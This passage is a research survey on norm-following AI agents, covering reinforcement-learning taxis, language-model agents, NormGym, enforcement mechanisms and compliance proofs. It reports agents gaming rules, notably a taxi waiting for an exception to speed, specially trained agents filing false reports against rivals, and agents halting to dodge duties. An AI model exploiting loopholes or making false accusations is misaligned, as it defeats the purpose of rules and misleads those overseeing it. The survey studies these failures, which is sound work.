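2. The avatars turn these facts into arguments. The company argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which is an exception to the ban on stopping. The police argue that there is parking nearby, which defeats the exception.
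3. The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments that these attack, and repeats the process with what is left. It accepts the parking argument and rejects the taxi exception, so the ban applies.
4. The taxi has stopped, so it receives a violation signal of −1, separate from its reward.

If two arguments attack each other, the program follows a ranking of the stakeholders. If the ranking does not settle the dispute, the program treats the norm as not applying, which favours the agent.

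After training, the operator can remove the avatars and keep their contents private. Investigators could reconnect them after an accident to find out which norms had applied. Trainers can also let people switch certain norms on or off while the agent is running, but the agent cannot follow a norm it was not trained on.

The learner has a strict version, which minimises expected violations first, and a tolerant version, which accepts any action within a set margin of the minimum. Suppose action *a* has no expected violations and earns 10, action *b* has 0.2 and earns 15, and action *c* has 1 and earns 20. The strict agent chooses *a*. With a margin of 0.3, the tolerant agent accepts both *a* and *b*, and chooses *b* because it earns more.

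The margin applies separately to each decision, and the procedure does not count past violations, so an agent with a margin of 1 can commit more than one violation per trip. Alcaraz and Ceci propose two other settings, reluctance and prudence, which shift an agent between judging actions by their results and following its duties strictly.

### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested both versions on a 10 × 10 grid of roads, pavements and walls. The taxi earns 100 points for collecting a passenger and delivering them to a building. It loses 1 point per step, or half a point at high speed. The norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. The last two have exceptions, which the avatars debate. One passenger waits on the road. Another pickup is at a parking spot, and the taxi loses 5 points there for the customer's inconvenience.

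| Test | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Basic version | 77 points, out of a possible 79 without violations |
| Taxi-B | Time is free until pickup, which earns a bonus | 140.5 points, the maximum without violations |
| Taxi-C | Random interventions enforce the speed limit despite any exception | The agent adapts and complies |
| Taxi-D | A pavement tile offers a shortcut | The strict agent avoids it; the tolerant agent takes it, for more reward and one violation |

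In Taxi-A, the agent could not tell exactly when morning would end, so it took a step back before collecting its passenger and lost two points. Training took 2 million steps, or about 10 minutes on a laptop.

These tests show that the parts work together, but not whether the debate improves on simpler methods. Alcaraz compared the strict and tolerant versions of π-NoCCHIO only with each other, not with an ordinary learner or an agent using Neufeld's original method.

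### Norm avoidance

The agent earned its perfect score in Taxi-B through behaviour that the designer had not intended. The speed limit had an exception for a taxi running late with a passenger in the evening. Waiting before pickup carried no penalty, so the agent waited until evening to qualify for the exception, then drove fast without breaking any norm.

*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term norm avoidance for when an agent follows a norm's formal terms while circumventing its purpose. People also did this during the COVID-19 lockdowns, when some adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

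Alcaraz's thesis defines avoidance for a learning agent. An exception has switched the norm off, the agent does what the norm would otherwise forbid, and it lacks a suitable excuse. There are two excuses:

- Something outside the agent's control triggered the exception, and the agent had no route to its goal that complied with the norm.
- The agent triggered the exception on a fully compliant route to one of its goals, and every compliant route to that goal would have triggered it.

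The printed definition requires both excuses, so under it a car would be wrong to drive on the pavement when an obstacle completely blocks the road. The thesis treats that behaviour as correct, so the definition makes sense only if either excuse is enough.

To apply it, the agent needs a test of responsibility. In the thesis, an agent is responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. For example, a tram that may speed only when it is late is responsible for its lateness if it could have left on time.

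Alcaraz proposes three remedies, each of which ranks the agent's aims in a fixed order:

- **Lex** minimises violations, then departures from norms that the agent itself switched off, and then maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two aims before reward, which are to reach as many goals as possible and to depart as little as possible from any norm, whoever switched it off.
- **Lex-O** uses the same order as Lex-C but excuses a departure if the agent switched the norm off while pursuing another goal legitimately.

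The thesis tests them on six small problems, alongside an agent that only maximises reward:

| Situation | Intended behaviour | Agents that achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road and there is no detour | Drive on the pavement | All four |
| An obstacle blocks the road but there is a longer detour | Take the detour | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| A household may buy grid energy only if it has used too little from a shared pool | Use the right amount and do not buy | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
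| The same household can give some of its pool energy to neighbours, which is also a goal | Share the energy, then buy | Lex-O |
| A tram may speed only when it is late | Leave on time | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
| The same tram can wait at a busy stop to serve more people, which is also a goal | Wait, keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |

The reward-maximising agent gets one of the six situations right, Lex four, Lex-C five and Lex-O all six. The right answer in the fourth situation is debatable, and Alcaraz suggests Lex-C to anyone who thinks the household should not buy energy after sharing it.

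The problems each have only a handful of states and no uncertainty, and the thesis derived them from the same distinctions that the remedies use. Alcaraz did not report applying the remedies to the taxi that waited for evening. For Lex-C and Lex-O, the designer must also list the agent's goals, and a badly chosen goal could justify avoidance under Lex-O. None of the remedies covers collusion. If two agents trigger exceptions for each other, each can treat its own exception as having an outside cause.

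### When avoiding a norm is legitimate

A commuter who walks to work avoids the duty to hold a train ticket, but people wouldn't call this a loophole. The duty exists so that passengers pay for their journeys, and the walker is not a passenger. Alcaraz's definition also excludes this case, because it covers only norms that an exception has switched off, and the ticket norm never applied to the walker.

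This distinction can depend on how the programmer wrote the rule. "Trams must not speed, except when late" and "Trams that are on time must not speed" forbid the same conduct, but the first has an exception and the second has a condition. A tram that deliberately runs late commits avoidance under the first version. Under the second, the norm does not apply to it, so the remedies would not detect anything wrong.

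The definition can also class behaviour that the rule-maker wants as avoidance. Suppose a railway lets people over 65 travel without a ticket outside peak hours, to relieve crowded trains. An agent planning a trip for a 70-year-old waits until the peak is over and books no ticket. This counts as avoidance because the agent brought about the exception by waiting and could have complied by buying a ticket for an earlier train. The taxi that waited for evening did much the same thing. The two cases differ in why the exception exists, and the designer would have to supply that reason because neither the agent's actions nor the text of the rule contains it.

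Alcaraz argues that software should meet a higher standard than people do. People have a right to adopt a dog whatever their motives, and a law against insincere adoptions would also stop genuine dog lovers. Artificial agents have no such rights, so a designer can require ideal behaviour from them. This argument is strongest for an agent like the tram, whose operator is responsible for public safety. It is weaker for an agent acting on behalf of someone like the 70-year-old, who is entitled to the free journey and would reasonably expect the agent to find it.

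## Norm-aware agents built on language models

Alcaraz's taxi needed hand-written avatars and 2 million training steps to follow three traffic norms. An agent built on a language model can take a norm as a sentence, such as "passengers must hold a valid ticket or pay a €60 fine", so nobody has to write a plan, a state machine or a penalty for it.

Putting a norm in an agent's instructions does not guarantee compliance. The agent must know the norm, apply it to the case and choose to follow it, and it can fail at any of these steps. It may have the ticket rule in its instructions but not work out that travelling on yesterday's day pass breaks it. Or it may work this out and board anyway because its user is in a hurry. Several experiments in 2026 tested these steps, with very different results for each.

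### What changes when a norm is ordinary text

In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) contrast classic systems, which express norms as formulas, with language-model agents, which receive them as plain-language instructions, such as to respect users' privacy. Training makes some responses more likely than others, so developers do much of the enforcement before the agent runs. The agent may also check a planned action against its instructions and decline to take it.

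Norms written as text handle unforeseen cases better than norms encoded as formal rules. A language model can usually give a sensible answer about roller skates in a park that bans vehicles, without a counts-as rule for roller skates. But the designer can no longer prove what the agents will do. Nobody can inspect what a term like "privacy" means inside the model, and the same prompt can produce different responses on different runs.

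Updating the agent's information is also hard. If a user tells a model that a company has a new chief executive, the model can use this for the rest of the session, but the next user gets an answer based on the old information. A railway that changed its fare rules would likewise have to put the new rules in every prompt or retrain the model. Bădică and colleagues expect future systems to combine formally stated principles with the model's ability to reason about context.

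### Where to keep the norms

The simplest way to give the agent a norm is to write it in the prompt. A programmer can then change the fare rule by editing a sentence, but the prompt does not reliably record which duties have arisen, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow the rule.

A separate component can keep that record and check the model's output. A working group at the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar sketched two versions, described in the report by De Vos and colleagues. In one, the model drafts a response and the component accepts, rejects or changes it. In the other, the component adds text to the prompt before the model responds. Only the first version can stop a bad response after the model has produced it.

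The group cites a 2024 Canadian legal case as an example of what such a component could prevent. Air Canada's chatbot had told a customer that they could apply for a refund, which contradicted the airline's policy. A check against the policy could have blocked that answer. If the chatbot had still sent it, a store of commitments would have recorded the promise, and the airline could have decided whether to honour it.

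Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, also keep norms, commitments and relationships outside the model. At each step, the agent adds an up-to-date selection of them to the model's input. They propose starting with a description of the agent's role, including its values and responsibilities, and adding norms to it, because a list of rules gives little guidance where no rule applies. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments. In such a design, the model can consider a duty only if the software selects it, so a selection error would look like disobedience to an outside observer.

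The third option is a formal norm base that the model consults, much as a BDI agent consults an eFLINT advisor. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests regularly updated knowledge bases of each jurisdiction's law, which an AI system could query while it works. A formal program always gives the same answer for the same facts. But the model has to translate the situation into the program's terms, and a wrong translation leads to a wrong answer. The Dagstuhl group listed this translation among the open problems.

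### The case for social agentic systems

The Dagstuhl group argued that popular tools for building language-model agents coordinate them too rigidly, for example with fixed graphs of tasks. It proposed "social agentic systems", in which people and software agents represent norms explicitly and communicate about them, including the consequences of breaking one. Agents in these systems can deviate from a norm when necessary and can negotiate exceptions.

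In the group's example, two researchers are travelling to a seminar at Dagstuhl. Jaime works in São Paulo and Pınar in Utrecht, and they have agreed to meet on the Sunday evening before the seminar starts. Their agents have to book the trips under several constraints:

- Utrecht University requires its staff to take the train to any city less than 700 km away.
- The University of São Paulo requires economy flights.
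- Jaime prefers one airline, because his loyalty membership lets him upgrade his ticket.
- Jaime and Pınar want to share a taxi from the nearest station, and the taxi firm closes at 20:00 on Sundays.

Then Pınar's train runs late, and she will miss the taxi. She could keep the appointment by flying. In the group's solution, the agent decides against a flight because it would break Utrecht's rule, be uncomfortable at this stage and waste public money. It then phones the taxi firm and negotiates a new pickup time only slightly outside opening hours.

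An agent like ν-BDI could already weigh the train rule against the meeting. The language model adds the telephone call and the other two objections to flying, which it generates because they are not in the agent's norm base. These additions are useful, but a generated norm has no authority, and Pınar might mistake it for university policy. The agent would have to tell her which of its reasons came from an actual rule.

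The group described an architecture but did not build it. It also pointed out that if the system's output is socially appropriate, a tester can't tell from that output whether the social component corrected a mistake or the model got it right unaided.

### The case against encoding norms by hand

The opposing view is that language models make hand-encoded norms unnecessary. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) point out that people have to translate each norm into logic before a symbolic agent can use it, and that this has limited such agents to simplified environments. They envisage robots that use a language model to learn norms and reason about them, without an explicit rule for every social situation.

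Participants at Dagstuhl disagreed about how far agents should rely on language models. Amit Chopra accepted that the models could reduce the work of encoding knowledge, but argued that current tools leave out the normative meaning of an agent's messages, such as which duties they create. Victor Charpenay wanted machines to keep communicating with one another in formal languages, and engineers to build interfaces that help people become fluent in those languages.

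The case against encoding norms is strongest for informal ones, such as knocking before entering a room. There are too many to write down, and a mistake usually does little harm. The case is weaker for refunds, contracts and safety rules, where the parties may later need to establish exactly what someone owed. A company could use a model to draft formal versions of those rules and have a person check them, which would save much of the work and still leave a record.

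### Norms for a software team

*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that combines a BDI agent with a language model. The imagined team, set in 2035, has a few people and tens or hundreds of agents that write, test and review code. Each agent has a library of plans in AgentSpeak, the language Jason is based on. A plan can query the language model about whether a task is feasible and then prompt it to write the code, so the plan determines the order of the work and the model fills in the steps.

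Norms are records with four fields: subject, object, antecedent and consequent. In one example, the testing agent must check for privacy leaks once the coding agent has implemented a task. The record has no field for a deadline or a sanction, so the testing agent could postpone the check indefinitely without violating the norm.

A component called the normative reasoner checks for compliance at three points:

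- **Goals:** if a goal involves storing users' input against a privacy norm, the agent rejects or revises it.
- **Plans:** if a plan for user authentication would write secret access keys into the code, the agent chooses another plan.
- **Actions:** if a badly configured tool records users' IP addresses, the agent detects this and removes them from the log.

The agent discards plans that break a norm, so it does not meet Winikoff and colleagues' requirement that a norm-aware agent be able to violate one knowingly. A company would probably want the agent never to break a ban on exposing access keys, but it might want the agent to be able to skip a required review to fix a serious security flaw at night.

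The agents coordinate through commitments. Suppose the team leader tells the coding agent that she will review its proposed change within 24 hours. The language model translates this into a formal commitment to review the change within 24 hours of the agent submitting it. This translation is an interpretation, because she may have meant 24 hours from the conversation. If she misses the deadline, the system can create a new commitment, such as one that assigns the review to someone else.

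Dam and colleagues have built the core of the individual agent. They have not yet implemented reasoning about norms across a team or commitments between people and agents, nor have they tested whether either improves the team's work.

### Recognising norms in stories and pictures

In an experiment published in March 2026, Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether models know common norms and can apply them to other people's behaviour. They used five norms: knocking on doors, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person.

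GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote six stories for each norm, 30 in all, and turned each story into a four-panel comic strip. In two of the six, somebody follows the norm, with or without praise. In three, somebody breaks it and gets no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. The last story illustrates a metanorm, which is a norm about enforcing other norms. In it, a bystander punishes both the person who broke the norm and the other bystanders who did nothing.

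Five models then answered eight questions about each story and each comic, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it. Their accuracy averaged 95.33% on the stories and 83.58% on the comics. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% and 92.5%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 92% and 76.66%. Metanorms were the hardest, with a median accuracy of 75% across stories and comics, compared with 95.8% for ordinary violations.

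These scores overstate how well the models did, because six of the eight questions had yes-or-no answers and most of the correct answers were "no". Based on the study's description of the stories, a program that always answered "no" would get about 69% of those six questions right. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on stories it had written itself. Chowdhury and colleagues checked for a similar bias in the comics by having another program draw one set of six, and GPT-4o still came first. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

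The norms would also have appeared many times in the models' training text. An agent that joins a new workplace or online community needs to learn rules it has never encountered.

### Earning admission to a debate

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests how a newcomer copes with norms that are invented or chosen arbitrarily. The newcomer is a small language model that has to answer difficult multiple-choice questions. Two other agents discuss the same questions and follow a hidden norm, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the others share their reasoning, which tends to improve its answers. If not, they reply only "No response." Complying helps the newcomer with its task, so the experiment mainly tests whether it can work out the norm.

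Newcomers that had only a record of their last ten debates rarely worked out the norm, even when the researchers used a leading model such as Claude Sonnet. Their accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. The researchers then added a "normative module", a program that edits the newcomer's message before the other agents receive it. They tried four types:

- **Direct edit** rewrites the message to resemble the other agents' messages.
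- **Infer and edit** first states the rule that the others seem to follow, then applies it.
- **Contrastive** compares accepted messages with rejected ones.
- **Theory of mind** estimates what each of the other agents takes the rule to be.

The modules greatly improved norm-following, but the results varied widely with the type of norm and the model that powered the module.

The researchers then gave individual agents harmless habits that nobody enforced, such as writing entirely in lower case. The modules copied the habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best tended to copy the most habits. In one test, the norm required a particular symbol, but a module inferred that every message also needed a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The modules that took rejections into account copied somewhat less.

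A person might also copy a few habits at first to be safe. Children do this, but Wynn and colleagues cite earlier research in which children copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside. To see whether the models would also copy less, the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before each answer. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply, and with Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best model for the modules, each fell by more than half.

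The researchers conclude that the models imitated behaviour without working out which parts of it the community enforced. The design supports this because habits belonged to individual agents, so a newcomer could have noticed that the community accepted messages without them. The word limit is harder to interpret, since it can also interfere with the norm. Under that limit, for example, nobody could follow a norm to write more than 400 words.

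*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar distinction to whole populations of language-model agents. It criticises studies that treat matching behaviour as proof of a shared norm, because agents can behave alike for other reasons. To identify a norm, researchers would also have to measure what the agents expect of one another.

### NormGym

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in November, using a simulated world. A newcomer enters a place such as a café or a clothing shop, laid out as a grid, with five to nine other agents. It has its own task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community follows one hidden norm, which might forbid a certain door, require a zigzag queue or reserve seats by shirt colour. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red X as a sanction, which everyone can see, and the newcomer also loses points for its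 own violations.

The 50 norms are all arbitrary. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn each one, and at every step it writes down its current guess at the norm. The researchers then keep its final description unchanged and test the newcomer in new situations, some in the same layout and some in a different one. They designed each test so that taking the shortest route would break the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes the whole task without a violation.

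| Newcomer | Success in the same layout (%) | Success in a different layout (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human attempts | 88.0 | 88.0 |

Four smaller models succeeded in at most 4% of tests. Fifty people each attempted two of 25 norms, and the researchers counted only the best performance on each, so the human figures show that people can solve the tasks, but not how well a typical person would do.

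Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from not working out the norm, rather than from failing to apply it. When the researchers told the model the norm, its success rate in the same layout rose from 44.0% to 90.7%. The increase was largest for queueing norms, from 20.8% to 91.7%.

The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps. They kept breaking norms after that, but their descriptions barely improved. A newcomer's description improved most after its own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after it observed compliant behaviour.

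In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction, but the model revised its rule only when one of its own moves received a red X. Human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and what happened after their own moves. An agent that has to break a rule to learn it would be a problem in a care home, one of the settings that Li and colleagues have in mind.

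In a test similar to the one with habits in the debate, the researchers also took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still scored 100% on six of the norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. This result is better than the one in the debate, perhaps because a red X identifies a violation more clearly than a refusal to reply. The researchers had also chosen norms that the model could already learn.

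Training helped a small model a little. After it practised choosing permitted actions and judging whether other agents' actions were permitted, its success rate on new norms rose from zero to 13.7%. But it still hardly revised its description of the norm after watching others.

### Agents that report their rivals

An agent that knows a norm may still break it if it gains by doing so. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) put the norms in every agent's prompt and studied what happened when some agents chose to break them. They simulated three competitive settings: marketing on social media, rival chatbot services and fishing in a shared lake. Agents could report one another for violations, and any agent the system removed earned nothing more.

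Half the agents in each simulation were "bad". The researchers produced some of these by training a model on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They produced others with prompts that ranged from instructions to win at all costs to instructions to use reports as a weapon.

The bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones, and they also abused the reporting system. At first, the system immediately removed any agent that was reported. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the specially trained agents filed many false reports against their rivals, although nobody had trained or instructed them to do so. The system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because a rival that overfishes also reduces everyone else's catch.

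The researchers compared five mechanisms for handling reports. The table gives the results for the specially trained agents. A score of 1 means the mechanism was no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores mean it removed more violators for each innocent agent removed.

| Mechanism | What happens after a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The system removes the accused agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
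| Checked | A small language model first reviews the accused agent's recent actions | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | As in Checked, but the system removes the reporter if the review rejects the report | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | Reports count according to the reporter's reputation, and a review starts when they add up to a set total | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | As in RepVote, but each false report damages the reporter's reputation more than the last | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

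In EscRepVote, an agent with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones has this reputation:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

The constant k sets how heavily false reports count. A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a review. If k is 3, an agent that files four true and four false reports ends up with a reputation of 6/37, or about 0.16. RepVote replaces the last term with f, so the same agent would have 6/11, or about 0.55, and could keep mixing true and false reports.

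The formula also penalizes honest mistakes heavily. With k at 3, a new agent whose first report is wrong drops to 1/3 and needs six confirmed reports to get back to 2/3. But the agent stays in the system, whereas Backfire would remove it. Such removals help explain why Backfire scored worse than chance in the chatbot setting.

No mechanism was best in every case. Backfire did very well against agents explicitly told to abuse reports, because they filed so many false reports that it quickly removed them. In the chatbot setting, it scored 6.83 against these agents, compared with 1.83 for EscRepVote. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Ye and Steinhardt recommend it to designers who don't know what kind of bad agent to expect.

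The scores measure whether a mechanism removes the right agents, not whether the threat of removal persuades an agent to comply. The simulations also lasted only 15 rounds, and they divided agents into good and bad from the start, which leaves out agents that would comply under one mechanism but not another.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) doubts that agents built on language models can respond to norms at all. It argues that a system built on optimisation can follow rules but lacks the internal structure that norms require, so its operators should treat it as an instrument and control it strictly. This is a higher standard than that of Winikoff and colleagues, whose commuter agent counts as norm-aware even if it buys a ticket only because the expected fine is more than the fare.

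### Law-following agents

Some researchers want AI agents to obey the law in general, not just the rules of one system. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an advanced AI agent should refuse to act illegally even when breaking the law would benefit the person it works for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal is based on agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. A human agent has an independent duty to obey the law, so an employer can't avoid responsibility by having someone else break it.

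Kolt and colleagues survey a broader field they call legal alignment. It includes making AI systems comply with laws, adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide their decisions, and using legal concepts as models for trust and cooperation. They present legal compliance as a minimum standard that other approaches can add to.

Both proposals build on law rather than on research into normative multi-agent systems. When Kolt and colleagues define their field, the earlier work they name is by legal scholars and AI alignment researchers. Yet many of the design questions are the same as in research on normative multi-agent systems. A designer must decide which laws apply, how to interpret them and whether to enforce them by technical means or legal sanctions. This last decision resembles the choice between regimentation and enforcement.

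The two traditions differ most over deliberate violations. O'Keefe and colleagues' agent rejects illegal actions, much like the filter that Dignum and colleagues argued against in 2000, whereas a norm-aware agent can choose to break a rule. An agent that always obeyed the law would be easier to trust, but it would depend more on a good interpretation of the law, because it could not avoid a bad result by disobeying.

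Kolt and colleagues list several methods of interpretation that a designer could choose. When Alcaraz's taxi waited until evening to qualify for an exception to the speed limit, it did nothing wrong under a textual reading, but it probably acted wrongly under a reading based on the rule's purpose.

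## Checking that an agent complies, and what has been deployed

A railway that lets a norm-aware commuter agent travel on its trains needs to know more than whether the agent bought a ticket yesterday. De Vos and colleagues separate three checks:

- **Validation:** does the formal norm express what the people behind the rule wanted?
- **Verification:** does the design of the system respect the formal norm?
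- **Compliance:** does the running system depart from the norm?

A system can pass two of these checks and fail the third. Suppose a programmer encodes the ticket rule as "has a ticket" instead of "has a valid ticket". An agent that always carries last week's ticket passes verification and compliance, but it breaks the railway's rule on every trip. Now suppose the norm is correct and the agent is designed to buy a valid ticket before boarding. If the ticket server goes down one morning and the agent boards anyway, it fails the compliance check.

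Validation requires people, because the program does not contain the rule-makers' intentions. The monitors described earlier check compliance. Verification can be done by proof, at least for a model of the system.

### Why stopping is not enough

An agent can avoid many violations by shutting itself down. van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, argue that this should not count as compliance. They study agents that have already decided to follow a set of norms and must adapt their behaviour to it. At each step, such an agent does the following:

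1. It looks for a move that its own program would make and that satisfies every norm.
2. If there is none, it looks for any other action it can perform that satisfies every norm. One option is a special "wait" action, which leaves the world as it is.
3. If no action satisfies the norms, it halts.

An agent is weakly compliant if every step it takes, apart from halting, satisfies the norms. The researchers proved that every agent following this procedure is weakly compliant with any set of norms, even a contradictory one, so a designer learns nothing by checking such an agent for weak compliance.

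Strong compliance also takes halts into account. The agent must have at least one possible run, and every step of every possible run must satisfy the norms. Because runs are infinite, the agent cannot avoid a duty by stopping early.

Their example is a robot in a care home. The patient's family requires it to leave the room as soon as they come in, and the doctor requires it to hold a device as soon as it is asked.

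| Situation | What the norms require next | What the robot does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither norm applies | Nothing | Follows its own program | Complies |
| The family comes in | Leave | Leaves | Complies |
| The doctor asks for help | Hold the device | Holds it | Complies |
| Both happen at once | Leave and hold the device | Halts | Violates both norms |

The robot is weakly compliant in all four situations, but the last one prevents it from being strongly compliant. From the family's point of view it is still in the room, and from the doctor's it is not holding the device.

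Waiting is different from halting. If a robot must not open a door in the next step but must open it in the step after that, it can satisfy both norms by waiting one step and then opening the door.

### When no agent can comply

van Riemsdijk and colleagues identify three kinds of conflict. The norms may require an action that the agent cannot perform, two different actions at the same time, or an action that another norm forbids. They proved that an agent is strongly compliant exactly when it can never reach a state in which every way of continuing involves such a conflict.

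Some sets of norms are impossible for any agent to satisfy. Suppose a security robot must both report its position and scan the room at every step. Either duty is easy on its own, but agents in this model perform one action at a time, so no design could satisfy both. The care robot's norms are less demanding, because a robot that never met the family and the doctor at the same moment could comply with them.

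The researchers express this as a test in linear temporal logic. They combine the norms with a few facts about how agents act, such as that an agent performs exactly one action per step. A strongly compliant agent exists if some infinite sequence of states satisfies the combined formula. Otherwise, the designer has to change the norms.

They also describe "safe" sets of norms, which guarantee strong compliance without a search through the agent's states:

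- **Bans on particular actions in the next step.** The agent can always wait instead.
- **Duties to perform an action in the next step**, provided that the agent can perform the action whenever the duty applies and that no two duties apply together.
- **Duties to do one thing before another**, such as a rescue robot's duty to send a message before it leaves a room.

A designer can use the second result to repair the care robot. If the family's norm applies only when the doctor has not asked for help, the two duties never apply at the same time. The robot is then strongly compliant as long as it can always leave or pick up the device when required. This repair gives the doctor priority, so the designer should check during validation whether the family would accept it.

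The third result shows a weakness in the standard. The rescue robot can comply with its norm by waiting in the room forever without sending the message. Ruling this out would require a norm that the robot must eventually leave, but the researchers excluded such norms from their language. The guarantees also cover each kind of norm separately. A ban on leaving the room is safe on its own but conflicts with the care robot's duty to leave.

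Two simplifications limit how far the proofs apply to a real robot. The agent considers only its next step, so it may walk into a conflict that an earlier choice would have avoided, as Pac-Man did under the normative supervisor. Also, only the agent's own actions change the world in this model, so the family could not come in while the robot was waiting. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to account for the environment and other agents. Their paper does not include an implementation.

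Strong compliance also applies only to the norms an agent has adopted. A commuter agent that decides to ride without a ticket could be strongly compliant with all its other norms, so a certificate of compliance would have to list the norms it covers.

### Proving that the institution works

A designer can also verify the institution around the agents. Dastani and colleagues developed a logic for this, to go with their programming language for institutions. The logic extends propositional dynamic logic, which describes the results of actions. In this notation, [a]p means that p is true after every way of carrying out action a, and ⟨a⟩p means that p is true after at least one. The formula [a]⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, means that a cannot happen.

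They state three properties of the railway station described earlier:

| Property | In the logic, with shortened names |
|---|---|
| A violation leads to the sanction | outside ∧ ¬ticket → [enter](violation ∧ fine) |
| Obedience avoids the sanction | outside → ⟨buy a ticket if needed; enter⟩(platform ∧ ¬fine) |
| Nobody can board without a ticket | outside ∧ ¬ticket → [enter; board]⊥ |

The second property needs an extra assumption, that the passenger has no earlier fine, because nothing in the program cancels one. The proof of the third property goes as follows:

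1. Entering changes only where the passenger is, so a passenger who enters without a ticket is on the platform without a ticket.
2. Boarding also changes only where the passenger is, so a passenger who then boards is on the train without a ticket.
3. Being on the train without a ticket counts as a regimented violation.
4. No state of the system may contain a regimented violation.
5. The passenger therefore cannot enter and then board.

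One of the published axioms contradicts this result. It states that an action is possible whenever its listed preconditions hold, and the only preconditions for boarding are being on the platform and not yet being on the train. The axiom therefore allows the passenger to board without a ticket, which the proof rules out. This makes the starting state contradictory too, so a designer could prove anything from it, including that nobody is ever fined. The remedy is to limit the axiom to actions that would not cause a regimented violation, which leaves the proof intact because it does not use the axiom.

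With that correction, a designer could prove before opening the station that the barrier and the fine work as programmed. This would not show that a €10 fine deters anyone. With several passengers, the proof also has to hold for every order in which they might act. Three passengers who each take three steps can act in 1,680 orders, and ten such passengers in more than 10²⁴. Dastani and colleagues planned a partly automatic proof checker to help with this. They restricted the method to closed systems, in which the programmer has access to the agents' programs.

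### Three institutions built for use

Proofs and simulations don't show whether anyone can run such a system with real participants. The most direct evidence is in *Fencing the Open Fields*, where Noriega describes three electronic institutions designed for practical use.

The first, Compranet, handled public procurement for Mexico's federal government. Its designers built a prototype in 1995, introduced the system gradually from 1996 and completed it around 2002. The law required federal ministries and state-owned companies, such as the oil company Pemex, to use it for their purchases and contracts. A buyer published a call for bids, suppliers asked questions and submitted bids, and the system enforced the deadlines and kept every document for audits and appeals. Each purchase took one to three months.

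People could do everything in Compranet without software agents, though suppliers used agents to find suitable calls and officials used them to gather evidence of misconduct. Compranet also left room for interpretation. To keep people honest, it relied on public information, the opposing interests of buyers and suppliers, heavy penalties and a central authority with the final word.

Once Compranet was running, the government also took the unusual step of rewriting the procurement regulations to describe what the system did. This makes validation much easier, but it lets the software's designers shape the law.

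The second institution, MASFIT, allowed buyers to bid remotely in several Spanish fish auctions at once. Here buyers needed agents, because no person could follow all the auctions and react in time. A buyer could use an agent of any design, but the institution accepted only valid bids at valid moments, so the agent could not break the auction rules and did not need to reason about them. When Noriega wrote, users were testing the system, and its commercial launch depended on whether the technology company was satisfied with the business model. In a 2007 paper, Noriega called it "a production system", but it is unclear what happened to it later.

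The third, still in progress, was a framework for running a company's information system as a set of electronic institutions, with hotels as the main example.

### What became of them

The hotel system was the most widely deployed of the agent-based ones. *A Hotel Information System implementation using MAS technology* (Robles, Noriega and colleagues, 2006) reported that it was running in 10 hotels with 2,040 rooms. Its agents passed information between staff, databases and business rules, and they only reacted to requests. A workflow engine set the order of events but did not control what the agents communicated. The researchers had not yet turned the system into an electronic institution.

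Two years later, Robles Pompa (2008), in *Enabling Intelligent Organizations*, reported that about 800 employees in 80 hotels used a more developed version. This is substantial use, but Robles Pompa founded the company that sold the system, and the company had a head start because its conventional hotel software was already running in more than 200 hotels by 2006. The deployment shows that an agent-based system can support daily work, but it does not test agents that decide whether to obey a norm.

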